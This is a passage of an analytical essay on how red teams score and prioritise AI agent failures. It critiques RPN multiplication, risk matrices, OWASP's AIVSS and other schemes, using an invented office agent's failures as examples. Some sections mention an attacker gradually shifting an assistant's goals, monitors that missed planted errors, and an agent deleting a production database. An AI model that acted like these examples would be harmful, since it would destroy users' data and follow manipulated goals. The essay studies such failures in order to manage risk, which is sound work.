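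Most of the findings that reached people were also false alarms. The simulator counted hidden macOS files as documents, so it expected 20 documents in each set when there were ten, and the monitor for missing documents raised an alarm in all 220 runs. Boston and colleagues disclose this and calculate that, without those alarms, the cut would have been 445-fold. But a bigger cut isn't necessarily better, because a rule that sent people nothing would produce the biggest cut. Even grouping the findings by monitor, with no severity ratings, would have reduced the list to six entries.

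The remaining 23 findings all come from a monitor that looks for statistical outliers. It compares each run with the others and flags those in which the agent extracted unusually little, which isn't necessarily harmful. The monitors didn't detect the planted errors, so those errors can't help show whether the flagged runs were harmful.

The findings that nobody reviewed are more worrying. The study defines a failure as critical if it misses significant findings, and this agent missed all 100 planted errors, partly because it read everything as an invoice. That fault produced the 10,057 mismatches, which were all labeled "marginal" and sent to automated tracking. Boston and colleagues count the diagnosis of this fault as a success, but the credit belongs to the monitoring. The fault caused about 46 findings in every run, which made it hard to overlook in the totals, even though the severity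 rating pushed it down the list.

Reviewers could have tested the filter by checking a random sample of the 10,210 discarded findings. If they had checked 300 and found nothing serious, they could have been 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of the discarded findings, or roughly 100, were serious. Confirming a lower limit would require a larger sample.

The experiment does support the more modest advice that a team should repair faults that affect every run before it ranks anything else, because such faults can hide the rest. The team should also enter each of these faults only once, so in an FMEA the 10,057 mismatches would be a single failure mode with the highest occurrence rating.

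Sorting by severity alone would also change which of the office agent's failures get attention. Under the dollar limits in MIL-STD-882E, the deleted database (F1) and the public customer folder (F5) are critical, at $1 million each, and the other three are negligible. A person would review F1 and F5 but not F4, which has the highest RPN.

### Ties and borderline scores

Tang and colleagues used a rubric that amounts to a small risk matrix. An AI model reads the record of a run and rates how likely the agent's actions are to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. A higher score means a safer run.

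| Chance that the actions cause harm | Mild harm | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 3 | 3 |
| Possible | 2 | 1 |
| Likely | 1 | 0 |

They took the design of this evaluator from ToolEmu, a test environment that Ruan and colleagues published in 2024, in which a language model imitates the agent's tools. Harm is mild if it is limited and usually reversible, such as the deletion of a non-critical file that the user can recover from the trash. It is severe if it is often irreversible, costs more than $1,000 or compromises someone's safety or private data.

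A likely mild harm and a possible severe harm both score 1. Mild harm is likely when the office agent reformats files outside the request (F2), and severe harm is possible when it makes a customer folder public (F5), because an outsider might find the folder. The two failures would tie, although a typical case of F5 costs 10,000 times as much. The severe category is also broad enough to cover both a mistaken $1,500 purchase and the loss of a production database.

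To decide what is "likely" here, the evaluator looks at a run in which the agent has already acted and judges whether that action will lead to harm. An occurrence rating would also include how often the agent takes the action. The evaluator's judgement also covers some of what an FMEA would count as detection. For example, if an agent sets a reminder wrongly, the evaluator should consider that the user might remember the event anyway. Tool calls that fail usually count as harmless.

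The tie didn't affect the published results, because Tang and colleagues used the rubric to separate safe runs from unsafe ones and passed only runs that scored 3. The tie would matter if a team used the scores of 0, 1 and 2 to decide which failures to fix first.

Syed and colleagues produced ties for a simpler reason. They rated five of their twelve failures critical and the other seven high, so 31 of the 66 possible pairs are tied. They say they haven't validated the ratings, so it would be unfair to treat the table as a finished ranking. Still, a team that copied it would have no basis for ranking the five critical failures.

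AIVSS gives scores to one decimal place, which avoids many exact ties. OWASP starts from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard score from 0 to 10 for the technical severity of a software flaw. The assessor then rates ten features of the agent, such as its autonomy, its tools and its memory, as 0, 0.5 or 1. The formula is:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of the ten ratings / 10) × threat multiplier

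AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown how to exploit it and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 with weak or no safeguards, 0.83 with partial ones and 0.67 with strong ones. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of an online assistant, which then gives inaccurate answers. The flaw has a CVSS score of only 2.1. The ten ratings add up to 6.5, so the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 5.0, and the final score is 7.1.

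OWASP calls these scores ordinal and tells users not to average them, although its formula adds and multiplies similar ratings. Scores of 9.0 or higher are critical, those from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, those from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, and anything lower is low. OWASP tells users to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are critical, but to treat 6.8 and 7.2 as meaningfully different because one is medium and the other high.

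This advice is consistent if only the bands count. AIVSS then becomes a four-level scale, which treats a score of 7.0 the same as 8.9 but differently from 6.9.

The advice is harder to defend as a statement about risk. OWASP tells users to ignore decimals within a band because a small difference doesn't show that one flaw is more dangerous in practice, but the same is true of a small difference across the border between bands. In the online assistant example, lowering one rating by half a point, such as changing long-term memory from full to partial, reduces the score from 7.1 to 6.7 and the band from high to medium. That one judgement changes the score by almost as much as the gap between 6.8 and 7.2.

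A half-point change in one rating moves the final score more when the CVSS score is low. The shift is 0.38 for a flaw with a CVSS score of 2.1, but only 0.03 for one with a score of 9.4. Two of OWASP's ten worked examples, the online assistant and a case of poisoned memory, would change band after a single half-point change. The poisoned-memory case would go from 8.9 to 9.1. A team could recalculate with each doubtful rating half a point higher and lower, and report both bands if the result crosses a border.

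The uplift also bunches scores near the top of the scale. By CVSS alone, three of the ten examples are critical, three high, three medium and one low. After the uplift, seven are critical and three high. The effect is strongest for very capable agents. If the ten ratings add up to 9 and the usual multipliers apply, a flaw with a CVSS score of 2 ends up at 9.0 and one with a score of 8 ends up at 9.7. Both are critical, so under OWASP's rule a team should treat them as equivalent.

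A strong safeguard multiplies a flaw's score by 0.67, so even the maximum score of 10 drops to 6.7, which is rated medium. A flaw with a strong safeguard therefore can't be rated high or critical, however much damage it could do. OWASP calls the multiplier provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their safeguards work.

AIVSS also does not include a measured failure rate. Its base score reflects how an attacker reaches the system, which privileges the attack requires and what it damages. These factors suit an attack that steals data, but they fit awkwardly when an agent reformats files by mistake, because there is no attacker.

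### Inputs that take over the total

Narayanan and Nagaraj deal with a different problem, in which many harmless items together outweigh one serious item. They wanted to decide how thoroughly a financial firm should test each of its agents. A simple approach is to multiply the agent's impact by its autonomy, then add points for every tool it can use. A tool that only reads internal data adds 0.5 points, and one that takes irreversible actions, such as wire transfers, adds 5.

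Under this approach, an agent that merely indexes documents can look dangerous. The simulated firm has one with an impact of 2, an autonomy of 1 and 60 read-only tools, which gives 2 + 30 = 32 points. An agent that values collateral for loans, with an impact of 7 and an autonomy of 3, gets only 29. Narayanan and Nagaraj call this the dominance problem. They solve it by capping the tool score at 20 and giving it less weight:

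risk = 0.6 × impact × autonomy + 0.4 × tool score

The indexing agent now scores 9.2, which puts it in the lowest tier, and the collateral agent scores 15.8, which puts it in the middle tier. The middle tier starts at 15.2 points and the top tier at 28.5.

The number of tools alone can move an agent into a higher tier, although the paper says it never can. The 8-point cap on the tool score guarantees only that an agent can't leave the lowest tier on that score alone. An agent with the same impact and autonomy as the collateral agent starts at 12.6 points, and 14 read-only tools would lift it to 15.4, in the middle tier. In the simulated firm, seven of the 17 agents would be in a lower tier if their tools didn't count. That may be reasonable, since an agent with more powerful tools can do more damage, but a firm should know that it happens.

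This scheme rates agents instead of failures, and it doesn't account for how often failures occur. Its lesson still applies to red-team findings. If a team ranked its agents by adding up the scores of all their findings, the 10,057 records of one fault in the audit experiment would outweigh all the other findings.

Averages have the opposite weakness, because several low scores can dilute one high score. In Satta Chiris and Mishra's AURA, an AI model or a person scores a planned action from 0 to 1 on criteria such as privacy, consent and reversibility. AURA then converts the weighted average of these scores to a scale from 0 to 100. With their sample thresholds, the system automatically approves actions that score below 30, applies safeguards to those between 30 and 60, and asks a person about those above 60. In their one worked example, an agent signs a user up to a website. The action scores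 58, so the agent must confirm the e-mail address and verify the user's identity before submitting the form.

Suppose instead that an action scores 1 for irreversibility and 0 on four other criteria with equal weight. The average is 20 out of 100, and the sample thresholds would let the agent go ahead without asking anyone. To catch such cases, Satta Chiris and Mishra also calculate how unevenly the scores are spread, and they recommend a targeted review when the average is low but the spread is high. A team that uses the method should therefore include the spread in its approval rule.

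### FMEA in development and in European rules

FMEA can be used before there is an agent to test. According to Boston and colleagues, *Introducing the ML FMEA*, a 2025 paper by Schmitt and colleagues, applies the method to the process of developing machine learning models for safety-critical uses. Manufacturers call this a process FMEA because it covers the steps of making a product instead of the product itself. For a machine learning model, one step might be labelling the training data, and a failure mode might be a batch of wrong labels. A team can use such an analysis to find where a weakness comes from, but not to decide which of its red-team findings to fix first.

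Regulation may encourage more work of this kind. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on the companies that sign it to model systemic risks, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes risk modelling as setting out the steps that lead from a hazard to a harm, then estimating how likely and how severe the harm is. It includes FMEA among the classical methods that developers could adapt for this.

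Touzet and colleagues also accept that precise numbers aren't always feasible. They cite the United Kingdom's National Risk Register as an example of a method between numbers and words. It uses a risk matrix to compare threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks. Their main complaint is that most published risk estimates for AI measure only what a model can do. They consider a capability score only one input to a risk estimate, because it leaves out who would misuse the model, against what target and with what result.

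By that standard, a list of RPNs would also be incomplete. The FMEA worksheet behind it, which lists causes and effects, would be more useful. But the worksheet treats each failure separately, while Touzet and colleagues want estimates that account for how events depend on one another.

### Comparisons with expert opinion and later harm

None of the six schemes comes with a comparison of its scores to harm that later occurred. Boston and colleagues used synthetic documents, Tang and colleagues used imitated tools, and Narayanan and Nagaraj used a simulated firm. Satta Chiris and Mishra describe benefits such as fewer unintended sign-ups but give no measurements.

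OWASP compared its scores with expert opinion by asking contributors to the project, in December 2025, to rank the ten kinds of risk that AIVSS covers. They put access control violations first, followed closely by unsafe interaction with critical systems and by manipulation of an agent's goals. But in the worked examples, goal manipulation has the lowest score of the ten, at 7.1, while cascading failures, which the contributors ranked near the bottom, score 9.4.

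Part of this disagreement may come from the choice of examples. The contributors ranked whole categories, while the formula scored one scenario from each, and the scenario for goal manipulation was a mild one in which an assistant gives inaccurate answers. A scenario in which the assistant makes payments would have scored higher. The contributors also didn't separate the risks very clearly, since their average scores covered only 31 percent of the possible range. OWASP sees the survey as support for its approach, but the respondents had helped develop it, and the two rankings differ in important places.

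Tang and colleagues more directly tested one part of the process, using AI models as raters. They collected 328 runs in which an agent had done something risky. A model given a short, neutral summary of the situation and the action recognised the risk more than 98 percent of the time. With the full record of the run, the rate fell to 60 to 88 percent, depending on the model. A team that uses an AI model to rate its findings may therefore get better results if the model summarises each run first.

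However, all 328 runs were risky, so a model that answered "yes" every time would have had a perfect score. The test measures how many risks the models missed, but not how many false alarms they would raise. The models were also from 2023 to 2025, and current ones may do better.

Comparing scores with actual harm would take longer. A team could score its findings, record every incident for several months and check whether the highest-scoring failures caused the most damage. This would work well for common failures, such as the office agent overwriting notes, which would happen uncaught about 80 times in 10,000 tasks. In the same tasks, the team should expect only 0.3 uncaught cases of a customer folder being made public, so it would probably see none and learn little about whether that score was right.

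Repairs also make the scores look too high, because teams usually fix the failures with the highest scores, and those failures then cause little harm. To avoid this, a team could compare the scores with incidents that happened before the repairs, or apply the scoring method to old findings whose consequences it already knows. In the second case, the raters should not know the consequences, because a failure will seem more severe to anyone who knows it led to a company losing its database.

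## Is it valid to multiply the three ratings?

Multiplying the ratings isn't valid if they record only an order, because the ranking then depends on which numbers the team chose as labels. A team that knows the real quantities behind its ratings, such as dollars and probabilities, can validly multiply those instead. RPN users often overlook this distinction. For example, *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health* (2025) multiplies three ten-point ratings and says the product "enabled objective comparison across risks".

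### The relabelling test

Ordinal ratings, like finishing places in a race, keep their meaning if you replace them with any other numbers in the same order. *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (Velleman and Wilkinson, 1993) explains in its summary of Stevens's theory that you could even use the ratings' square roots.

A conclusion about the failures themselves should therefore hold under every such relabelling. *Measured Inference* (Mayo-Wilson, 2025) illustrates the general rule with height. "Ada is more than twice as tall as Boris" makes sense without a unit because changing the unit can't change whether it is true. "Ada is three taller than Boris" needs a unit, since it could be true in inches and false in feet.

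The RPN fails this test. Suppose the team relabels severity 9 as 30 and severity 10 as 40. The ten levels stay in the same order, and the team's judgment of each failure hasn't changed.

| Finding | RPN with the usual labels | RPN with severity 9 relabelled as 30 |
|---|---|---|
| F1: deletes a production database | 72 | 240 |
| F2: reformats files outside the request | 72 | 72 |
| F3: invites the wrong colleague | 72 | 72 |
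| F4: overwrites a colleague's notes | 144 | 144 |
| F5: makes a customer folder public | 54 | 180 |

F5 moves from last place to second, and F4 drops from first to third. The label of 30 has a real precedent, since Hayes and colleagues gave the top level of their six-point scale a value of 24.

Switching between common numbering schemes can also reverse a ranking. Krisper lists several such schemes for the same five levels, from very low to very high. The table compares two risks under four of them. The first risk is very low on one factor and very high on the other, and the second is low on one and medium on the other.

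| Labels for the five levels | Very low × very high | Low × medium |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 20 | 24 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 16 | 8 |

The second risk scores higher with the first three sets of labels, but the first risk scores twice as high with the last set. Krisper also warns against starting a scale at 0, because a single zero makes the product zero, however extreme the other ratings are.

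The choice between multiplying and adding is just as arbitrary for ordinal ratings, and it can affect what engineers have to build. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (Braband, 2016) examines a draft security standard for industrial control systems. In the standard's sample calculation, the user multiplied a likelihood from 1 to 5 by an impact from 1 to 5, divided the product by 4 and converted the result into a required security level. A likely threat with a minor impact scored 4 × 2 = 8 and required level 1, which protects against casual or accidental violations. A possible threat with a moderate impact scored 3 × 3 = 9 and required level 2, which protects against deliberate attacks by simple means. If the drafters had added the ratings, both threats would have scored 6. Braband asks why they multiplied, and what B × C would mean if the levels had letters instead of numbers.

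### What the order of the ratings does settle

Some comparisons stay the same if the team replaces the ratings with other positive numbers in the same order. F4 has the same severity as F3 and higher ratings for occurrence and detection, so its product is always larger. Mayo-Wilson gives a similar example from cross-country running. If every runner on one team finishes ahead of every runner on the other, the first team has the faster average time, even if nobody timed the race.

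F4 and F3 are the only such pair among the ten pairs of findings. In each of the other nine, each failure has a higher rating than the other on at least one scale, so the team could rank either one first by widening the gaps between the numbers on a scale where it rates higher. For instance, F1 happens more often than F5, but F5 is slightly harder to detect. If the team relabelled detection level 3 as 10 and raised the levels above it to match, F5 would score 180 and F1 would score 72.

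To rank the other nine pairs, a team needs to know how large the gaps between ratings are and how much each scale matters. A team that multiplies the ratings makes assumptions about both, usually without noticing. Franceschini and Galetto identify two of these assumptions. The first is that severity, occurrence and detection are equally important, and the second is that a given number means the same level of danger on all three scales. If the second were true, any relabelling would have to be the same on all three scales, but this would settle only one more pair, ranking F1 above F5.

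### Gaps, ties and uneven steps

Multiplication also produces an unevenly spaced scale. Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, points out that the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings give only 120 different products. Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi (2019), in *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers*, note that this leaves 88 percent of the range from 1 to 1,000 empty. The six highest possible scores are 1,000, 900, 810, 800, 729 and 720. *Risk analysis for long term disposal of radioactive nuclear waste* (2018) gives 17 as an example of an impossible score, because it is a prime number larger than 10.

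The gaps between possible scores do little harm by themselves, since a ranking needs only an order. They mainly mislead people who treat the distance between two scores as meaningful. A drop from 1,000 to 900 looks substantial but reflects a change of one point on one scale.

Ties are a more serious problem. As many as 24 combinations of ratings produce the same score, and Ciani and colleagues give 60, 72 and 120 as examples. F1, F2 and F3 all score 72, one of the scores with the most combinations.

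Wheeler uses the 15 combinations that score 360 to show how different tied failures can be. Of the 1,000 possible combinations, 862 score lower than 360. He compares two of the 15 using the car industry's rating tables. One is a safety hazard that occurs without warning, affects about one vehicle in three and has a moderately high chance of being caught during design (10 × 9 × 4). The other is a flaw in fit and finish that also affects about one vehicle in three but that design checks cannot catch (4 × 9 × 10). A team that ranked failures by RPN would give them equal priority.

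Better detection lowers the hazard's expected cost, so the gap between the two failures is smaller than the severity ratings alone suggest. But with the dollar and probability values used for the office agent, a failure rated 10, 9 and 4 would still cost about 400 times as much per task as one rated 4, 9 and 10.

Shorter scales don't solve the problem. One of Wheeler's clients used only the ratings 1, 3, 6 and 9, and the 64 possible combinations gave 16 different scores.

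Bowles (2005), in *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization*, objects to the arithmetic on ordinal numbers, the gaps and the ties. He adds that a small change in one rating can have very different effects on the score, depending on the other two. One more point of severity adds 64 to the RPN if occurrence and detection are both 8, as Ciani and colleagues calculate, but only 1 if they are both 1. For the office agent, one more point of severity would add 72 to the RPN of the reformatted files (F2) and only 8 to that of the deleted database (F1), yet it would raise the expected loss per task by about $19 for F2 and about $432 for F1.

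### The expected losses of the five findings

The office agent's ratings stand for dollars, rates and shares of failures missed, so a team can work out the expected loss directly:

expected loss per task = rate per task × share missed × loss from an uncaught case

| Finding | Calculation | Expected loss per task | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1: deletes a production database | 0.001 × 0.2 × $1,000,000 | $200 | 72 |
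| F5: makes a customer folder public | 0.0001 × 0.3 × $1,000,000 | $30 | 54 |
| F2: reformats files outside the request | 0.1 × 0.9 × $100 | $9 | 72 |
| F4: overwrites a colleague's notes | 0.01 × 0.8 × $1,000 | $8 | 144 |
| F3: invites the wrong colleague | 0.001 × 0.6 × $1,000 | $0.60 | 72 |

F4 has the highest RPN but ranks fourth by expected loss, while F5 has the lowest RPN but ranks second. The three failures tied at an RPN of 72 differ more than 300-fold in expected loss, from $0.60 to $200. Of the ten possible pairs, the RPN orders two correctly and five incorrectly, and ties the other three. One of the five hardly counts as an error, because ratings this coarse can't separate $9 from $8.

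The errors arise because equal ratios between ratings don't correspond to equal ratios between the quantities behind them:

| Change in rating | Effect on the RPN | Effect on the expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Severity from 3 to 9 | 3 times as high | 1,000 times as high |
| Occurrence from 4 to 8 | 2 times as high | 100 times as high |
| Detection from 2 to 8 | 4 times as high | 4 times as high |

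Only the detection rating is proportional to what it measures, since a rating of 8 means that the controls miss four times as many failures as a rating of 2. The severity and occurrence scales are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the quantity by the same factor, here about 3.2. Krisper warns against combining linear and logarithmic scales in one score. Doing so in the RPN gives the linear scale far too much weight, which favours failures that are hard to detect, such as F2 and F4, over expensive ones.

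For these scales, the expected loss in dollars simplifies to:

D × 10^((S + O − 9)/2)

Under the formula, failures with the same RPN can have very different expected losses. Of the 24 combinations that score 72, the least costly has severity 3, occurrence 3 and detection 8, with an expected loss of about $0.25 per task. The most costly include severity 9, occurrence 8 and detection 1, with an expected loss of $10,000 per task. This is about a 40,000-fold difference, compared with the almost thousandfold difference that Braband found between equal scores in a typical scheme.

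Braband suggests two basic requirements for such scores: similar risks should get the same score, and equal scores should mean similar risks. The RPNs of the five findings violate both. F2 and F4 have nearly the same expected loss, but one's RPN is twice the other's, and F1 and F3 have the same RPN but very different expected losses.

These five findings are invented, so they show how badly the RPN can mislead a team but not how often it does. The comparison also uses expected loss as the standard. A team that cares more about disasters than about average loss would want F1 and F5 ranked even further ahead.

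### Can useful results justify the arithmetic?

Statisticians have disputed Stevens's restrictions for decades. Velleman and Wilkinson argue that experience is the proper test of a method, and that the calculations he forbids have often given useful results. Stevens conceded in 1951 that most of the scales psychologists used to good effect were ordinal, and that averaging such data had "a kind of pragmatic sanction".

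Velleman and Wilkinson also retell a 1953 story by the statistician Lord, in which a professor is accused of selling unusually low football shirt numbers to first-year students. Shirt numbers only identify players, but a statistician averages them anyway to test the accusation. This makes sense because the dispute is about the numbers themselves. Similarly, a red team could average its severity ratings to find out whether its raters have become stricter over time.

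However, which failure to fix first is a question about harm, not about the numbers themselves. On Mayo-Wilson's view, people may calculate whatever they like from the numbers, but they need a further assumption to draw a conclusion about what the numbers measure. For the RPN, the assumption is that failures with higher products do more harm. Evidence could support this for a particular set of scales, but none of the published agent-scoring schemes discussed earlier includes a comparison of its scores with later harm.

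Ciani and colleagues defend the classical RPN more cautiously, on practical grounds. They compared several replacement formulas, found drawbacks in all of them and concluded that the classical RPN remains suitable in many real cases. But in their general comparison they assessed properties such as gaps, ties and the spread of scores, and a formula that does well on all of these can still rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

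### An aid to discussion

Some defenders say the RPN was never meant to measure risk. *Risk analysis for long term disposal of radioactive nuclear waste* calls it a measure of priority and advises teams to work on a failure that scores 900 before one that scores 30. That advice is sound for scores so far apart. A score of 900 requires two ratings of 10 and one of 9, so a failure that scores 30 can be worse on only one scale, by one point. The office agent's scores run from 54 to 144, and there is no such guarantee in that range. Calling the result a priority doesn't help there, because relabelling severity changes the priorities too.

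One reader of Wheeler's article defended the RPN as an aid to engineering judgement, not a substitute for it. This defence works if the team discusses each failure and feels free to overrule the number. But a team that accepts it can't also let a cut-off of 100 determine what gets fixed, because then the number would be replacing their judgement. Wheeler objects only to multiplying the ratings. He recommends keeping all three and combining them into a three-digit code, and he thinks an FMEA can reveal overlooked problems before production, when there are no data.

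Another reader, Christopher Vallee, argued that severity alone is a poor guide. Work at 1,000 feet is more dangerous than work at 10 feet, but if the higher work is under control and the lower work causes 60 incidents a month, the lower work may deserve attention first. He is right that a team has to weigh frequency against severity, but his example doesn't show that it should do so by multiplying two ordinal ratings.

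### Forced action on severe failures

A team can also add a rule that severe failures get attention whatever their RPN. Franceschini and Galetto describe a policy of analysing every failure with a severity above 9 or an RPN above 500. None of the office agent's five failures exceeds either limit. If the team instead acted on every failure with a severity of 9 or more or an RPN above 100, it would address F1, F5 and F4, which include the two most costly.

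A third reader of Wheeler's article sorts failures into three severity classes (9 to 10, 4 to 8, and 1 to 3) and uses the RPN only to rank failures within each class. For the office agent, this gives the order F1, F5, F4, then F2 and F3 tied, which is close to the order by expected loss. Relabelling the scales cannot move a failure into another class.

These rules fix the worst errors, but using them means accepting that the RPN can't be trusted to compare serious failures with minor ones. They also create errors at the borders between classes. Suppose one failure has a severity of 8 and happens in every task, while another has a severity of 9 and happens about once in 32,000 tasks. If both are equally hard to detect, the first has 10,000 times the expected loss of the second but is ranked below it. Franceschini and Galetto make a related complaint that such policies are rigid because they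 always treat severity as the most important factor.

### Comparing fixes instead of failures

A recent defence comes from proton therapy, a form of radiation treatment. In *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance*, Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues (2026) used RPNs to compare three ways of checking a patient's treatment plan. Experts rated 44 failure modes, first without any check and then with each type of check. Checks based on the machine's log files reduced the total RPN by 40.3 percent, physical measurements by 34.7 percent and an independent dose calculation by 8.5 percent.

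Emert and colleagues accept that multiplying ordinal ratings is not formally valid and that the RPN is unreliable for ranking individual failures. They treat it only as a score that rises with the underlying risk. They think it can still show how different checks change the same workflow, if raters use the same scales throughout and conclusions are drawn only from broad patterns.

If a check lowers only one of a failure's ratings, that failure's RPN falls whatever labels the scale uses. But comparing total RPNs can give different results under different labels. For example, one possible fix for the office agent halves F4's detection rating from 8 to 4, and another halves F1's from 2 to 1.

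| Fix | Reduction in total RPN | Reduction with severity 9 relabelled as 30 | Reduction in expected loss per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better detection of F4 | 72 of 414 | 72 of 708 | $4 of $247.60 |
| Better detection of F1 | 36 of 414 | 120 of 708 | $100 of $247.60 |

By total RPN, the fix for F4 looks twice as good as the fix for F1. After the relabelling, the fix for F1 looks better, and it saves 25 times as much money. Comparing fixes instead of failures therefore doesn't avoid the problem, unless one fix leaves every rating of every failure at least as low as the other does.

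The proton therapy results don't meet that condition, because each kind of check was strongest in a different part of the workflow. Log files did only slightly better than measurements, and that difference could depend on the labels. Both did much better than the dose calculation, and that result seems more likely to hold with other labels, but only a recalculation could confirm it. Emert and colleagues warn against reading their ranking as a reason to replace one check with another.

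### Multiplying real quantities

The strongest reply is to multiply the quantities themselves instead of their ratings. Flaig (2015), in *Rethinking Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, and Kmenta and Ishii, in *Scenario-Based Failure Modes and Effects Analysis Using Expected Cost*, both propose expected cost for this reason. Cost and probability are on ratio scales, so switching from dollars to euros multiplies every result by the same factor and doesn't change the ranking.

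Flaig only partly applies this. He divides cost times probability by 11 − D, where D is still an ordinal detection rating. For F1, dividing by 9 gives an expected cost of $111, while using the measured share of failures missed gives $200. The order of the five findings happens to stay the same, but another set of detection labels could change it.

A team that uses expected cost fully answers the measurement objection but concedes the critics' main point, because the ratings become shorthand for estimates that the team has to make and defend. Those estimates are hard to make when the harm is an injury or a loss of trust, as a reader of Flaig's article pointed out, and easier when repair costs are known. *Cost consequence of failure in failure mode and effect analysis* models the cost when an electronic control module in a car fails in service. The researchers simulated the average cost for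 each combination of severity and occurrence, then converted the results into a nine-point ordinal scale. Such a scale is convenient for display, but a team doing further calculations should use the original costs.

If ratings are logarithmic, a team can add them, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. As long as each point on every scale multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor, the sums rank failures in the same order as the products of the quantities would, apart from rounding. The latest edition of the IEC's international FMEA standard (IEC, 2018) added alternative ways of calculating the RPN. According to Ciani and colleagues, one of them is this sum, which Braband had helped develop.

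Adding is valid only if the scales are logarithmic with equal steps, so ratings that only give an order can't be added. Many published scales don't meet this condition. In the car industry's occurrence table, moving from 2 to 3 makes a failure ten times as frequent, while moving from 9 to 10 makes it only 1.5 times as frequent. The office agent's severity and occurrence scales do meet it, but its detection scale is linear, so the team would have to convert it first. Adding also produces more ties than multiplying. On ten-point scales, there are only 28 possible sums, and up to 75 combinations have the same sum.

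## When does a risk matrix rank two failures wrongly?

A risk matrix can rank two failures wrongly when their cells cover overlapping ranges of risk, and every grid has some cells that overlap in this way. Each cell is a rectangle of likelihoods and severities, and every failure inside it gets the same priority level. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, worked out which of the resulting errors a careful designer can avoid. He measured risk as probability times severity, the same formula used for the expected losses of the office agent's failures.

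### Straight borders and curved lines of equal risk

Suppose that both axes run from 0 to 1, where a severity of 1 is the worst loss the team considers. All failures with the same risk r then lie on one curve:

probability = r / severity

The curve of equal expected loss slopes downward because a less severe failure has to happen more often to cause the same loss. The cell borders are horizontal or vertical, so the curve cuts through the cells.

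For example, suppose a grid divides each axis into thirds and rates the middle cell Medium and the cell for severe but unlikely failures Low. It rates a failure with a probability of 0.35 and a severity of 0.35 above one with a probability of 0.3 and a severity of 0.9, even though the first has a risk (probability times severity) of 0.12 and the second 0.27.

Changing the severe but unlikely cell to Medium replaces one ranking error with another. That cell also includes a failure with a probability of 0.01 and a severity of 0.7, whose risk is 0.007. That failure would now rank above one with a probability and severity of 0.3 each, which is rated Low but has a risk of 0.09.

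Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, objects that risk also depends on how strongly the decision maker wants to avoid each outcome. A company that could survive ten losses of $100,000 might not survive one of $1 million. Accounting for this changes the shape of the curves, but they still slope downward, and the straight borders still cut across them, as long as higher probability and higher severity both make a failure worse.

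### Cox's three rules

Since no grid can avoid errors altogether, Cox asked what a grid should at least guarantee. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a blog post that explains his proofs, sets out three rules. With Low as the bottom level and High as the top one, they are:

- Weak consistency: every failure rated High has a larger risk than every failure rated Low.
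- Betweenness: any upward-sloping line from a Low cell to a High cell passes through a cell with a level in between. A tiny increase in probability and severity therefore can't take a failure straight from Low to High.
- Consistent colouring: a cell is High if it shares curves of equal risk with High cells and none with Low cells, and Low in the opposite case. A cell that shares curves with both is in between.

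Under weak consistency, a High cell can never share an edge with a Low cell. Suppose a Low cell ends at a severity of 0.5, a High cell begins there, and both cover probabilities from 0.5 to 1. A failure with a severity of 0.49 and a probability of 0.9 is rated Low, with a risk of 0.44. A failure with a severity of 0.51 and a probability of 0.6 is rated High, with a risk of 0.31. The Low failure has the higher risk, which violates weak consistency. Such a pair exists at any shared edge, because risk changes along the edge but hardly changes in a small step across it.

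Weak consistency also keeps High cells out of the bottom row and the left column, provided that the lower-left cell is Low. Every cell in the bottom row contains risks close to zero, because the row includes probabilities down to zero. On the grid of thirds, risks in the lower-left cell reach 1/3 × 1/3, or 0.11. If the lower-right cell were High, a failure with a severity of 1 and a probability of 0.05 would be rated High with a risk of 0.05, below that of some failures rated Low. The same argument applies to the left column with the axes swapped.

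A two-by-two grid can't satisfy all the rules. Only its upper-right cell can be High, and that cell touches the Low cell at a corner, so a diagonal line can pass from Low to High without crossing another cell.

Cox's theorem covers larger grids. If a grid satisfies all three rules, every cell in the left column and bottom row is Low, and no cell in the second column from the left or second row from the bottom is High. The second part follows from the first because a High cell in that column or row would share an edge with a Low cell.

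On the grid of thirds, simple arithmetic shows why the bottom row has to be Low. The largest risk in that row is 1 × 1/3, or 0.33, while the smallest risk in the upper-right cell is 2/3 × 2/3, or 0.44. The bottom row therefore shares curves with the Low corner but none with the High one. The same holds for the left column. Betweenness then makes the middle cell Medium, and the two remaining cells are Medium because they share curves with both Low and High cells. Only one three-level colouring is left:

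| Probability | Severity 0 to 1/3 | Severity 1/3 to 2/3 | Severity 2/3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 to 1 | Low | Medium | High |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | Low | Medium | Medium |
| 0 to 1/3 | Low | Low | Low |

A four-by-four grid also has only one such colouring, with four High cells in the upper-right corner. According to Krisper, a five-by-five grid has two.

Some published grids break the rules. In MIL-STD-882C, an older edition of the military safety standard, a remote catastrophic mishap is High, while an improbable critical one is Low. These two cells meet at a corner, which violates betweenness, and the same violation occurs at two other corners of the grid. In the current edition, MIL-STD-882E, the same two cells are Serious and Medium, and no Low cell touches a High one.

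A grid can follow the rules and still not be useful. All five of the office agent's failures happen in at most one task in ten, so they would all be in the bottom row of the grid of thirds. The deleted database (F1), at $200 per task, and the wrong invitation (F3), at $0.60 per task, would both be rated Low.

### How many comparisons a matrix can settle

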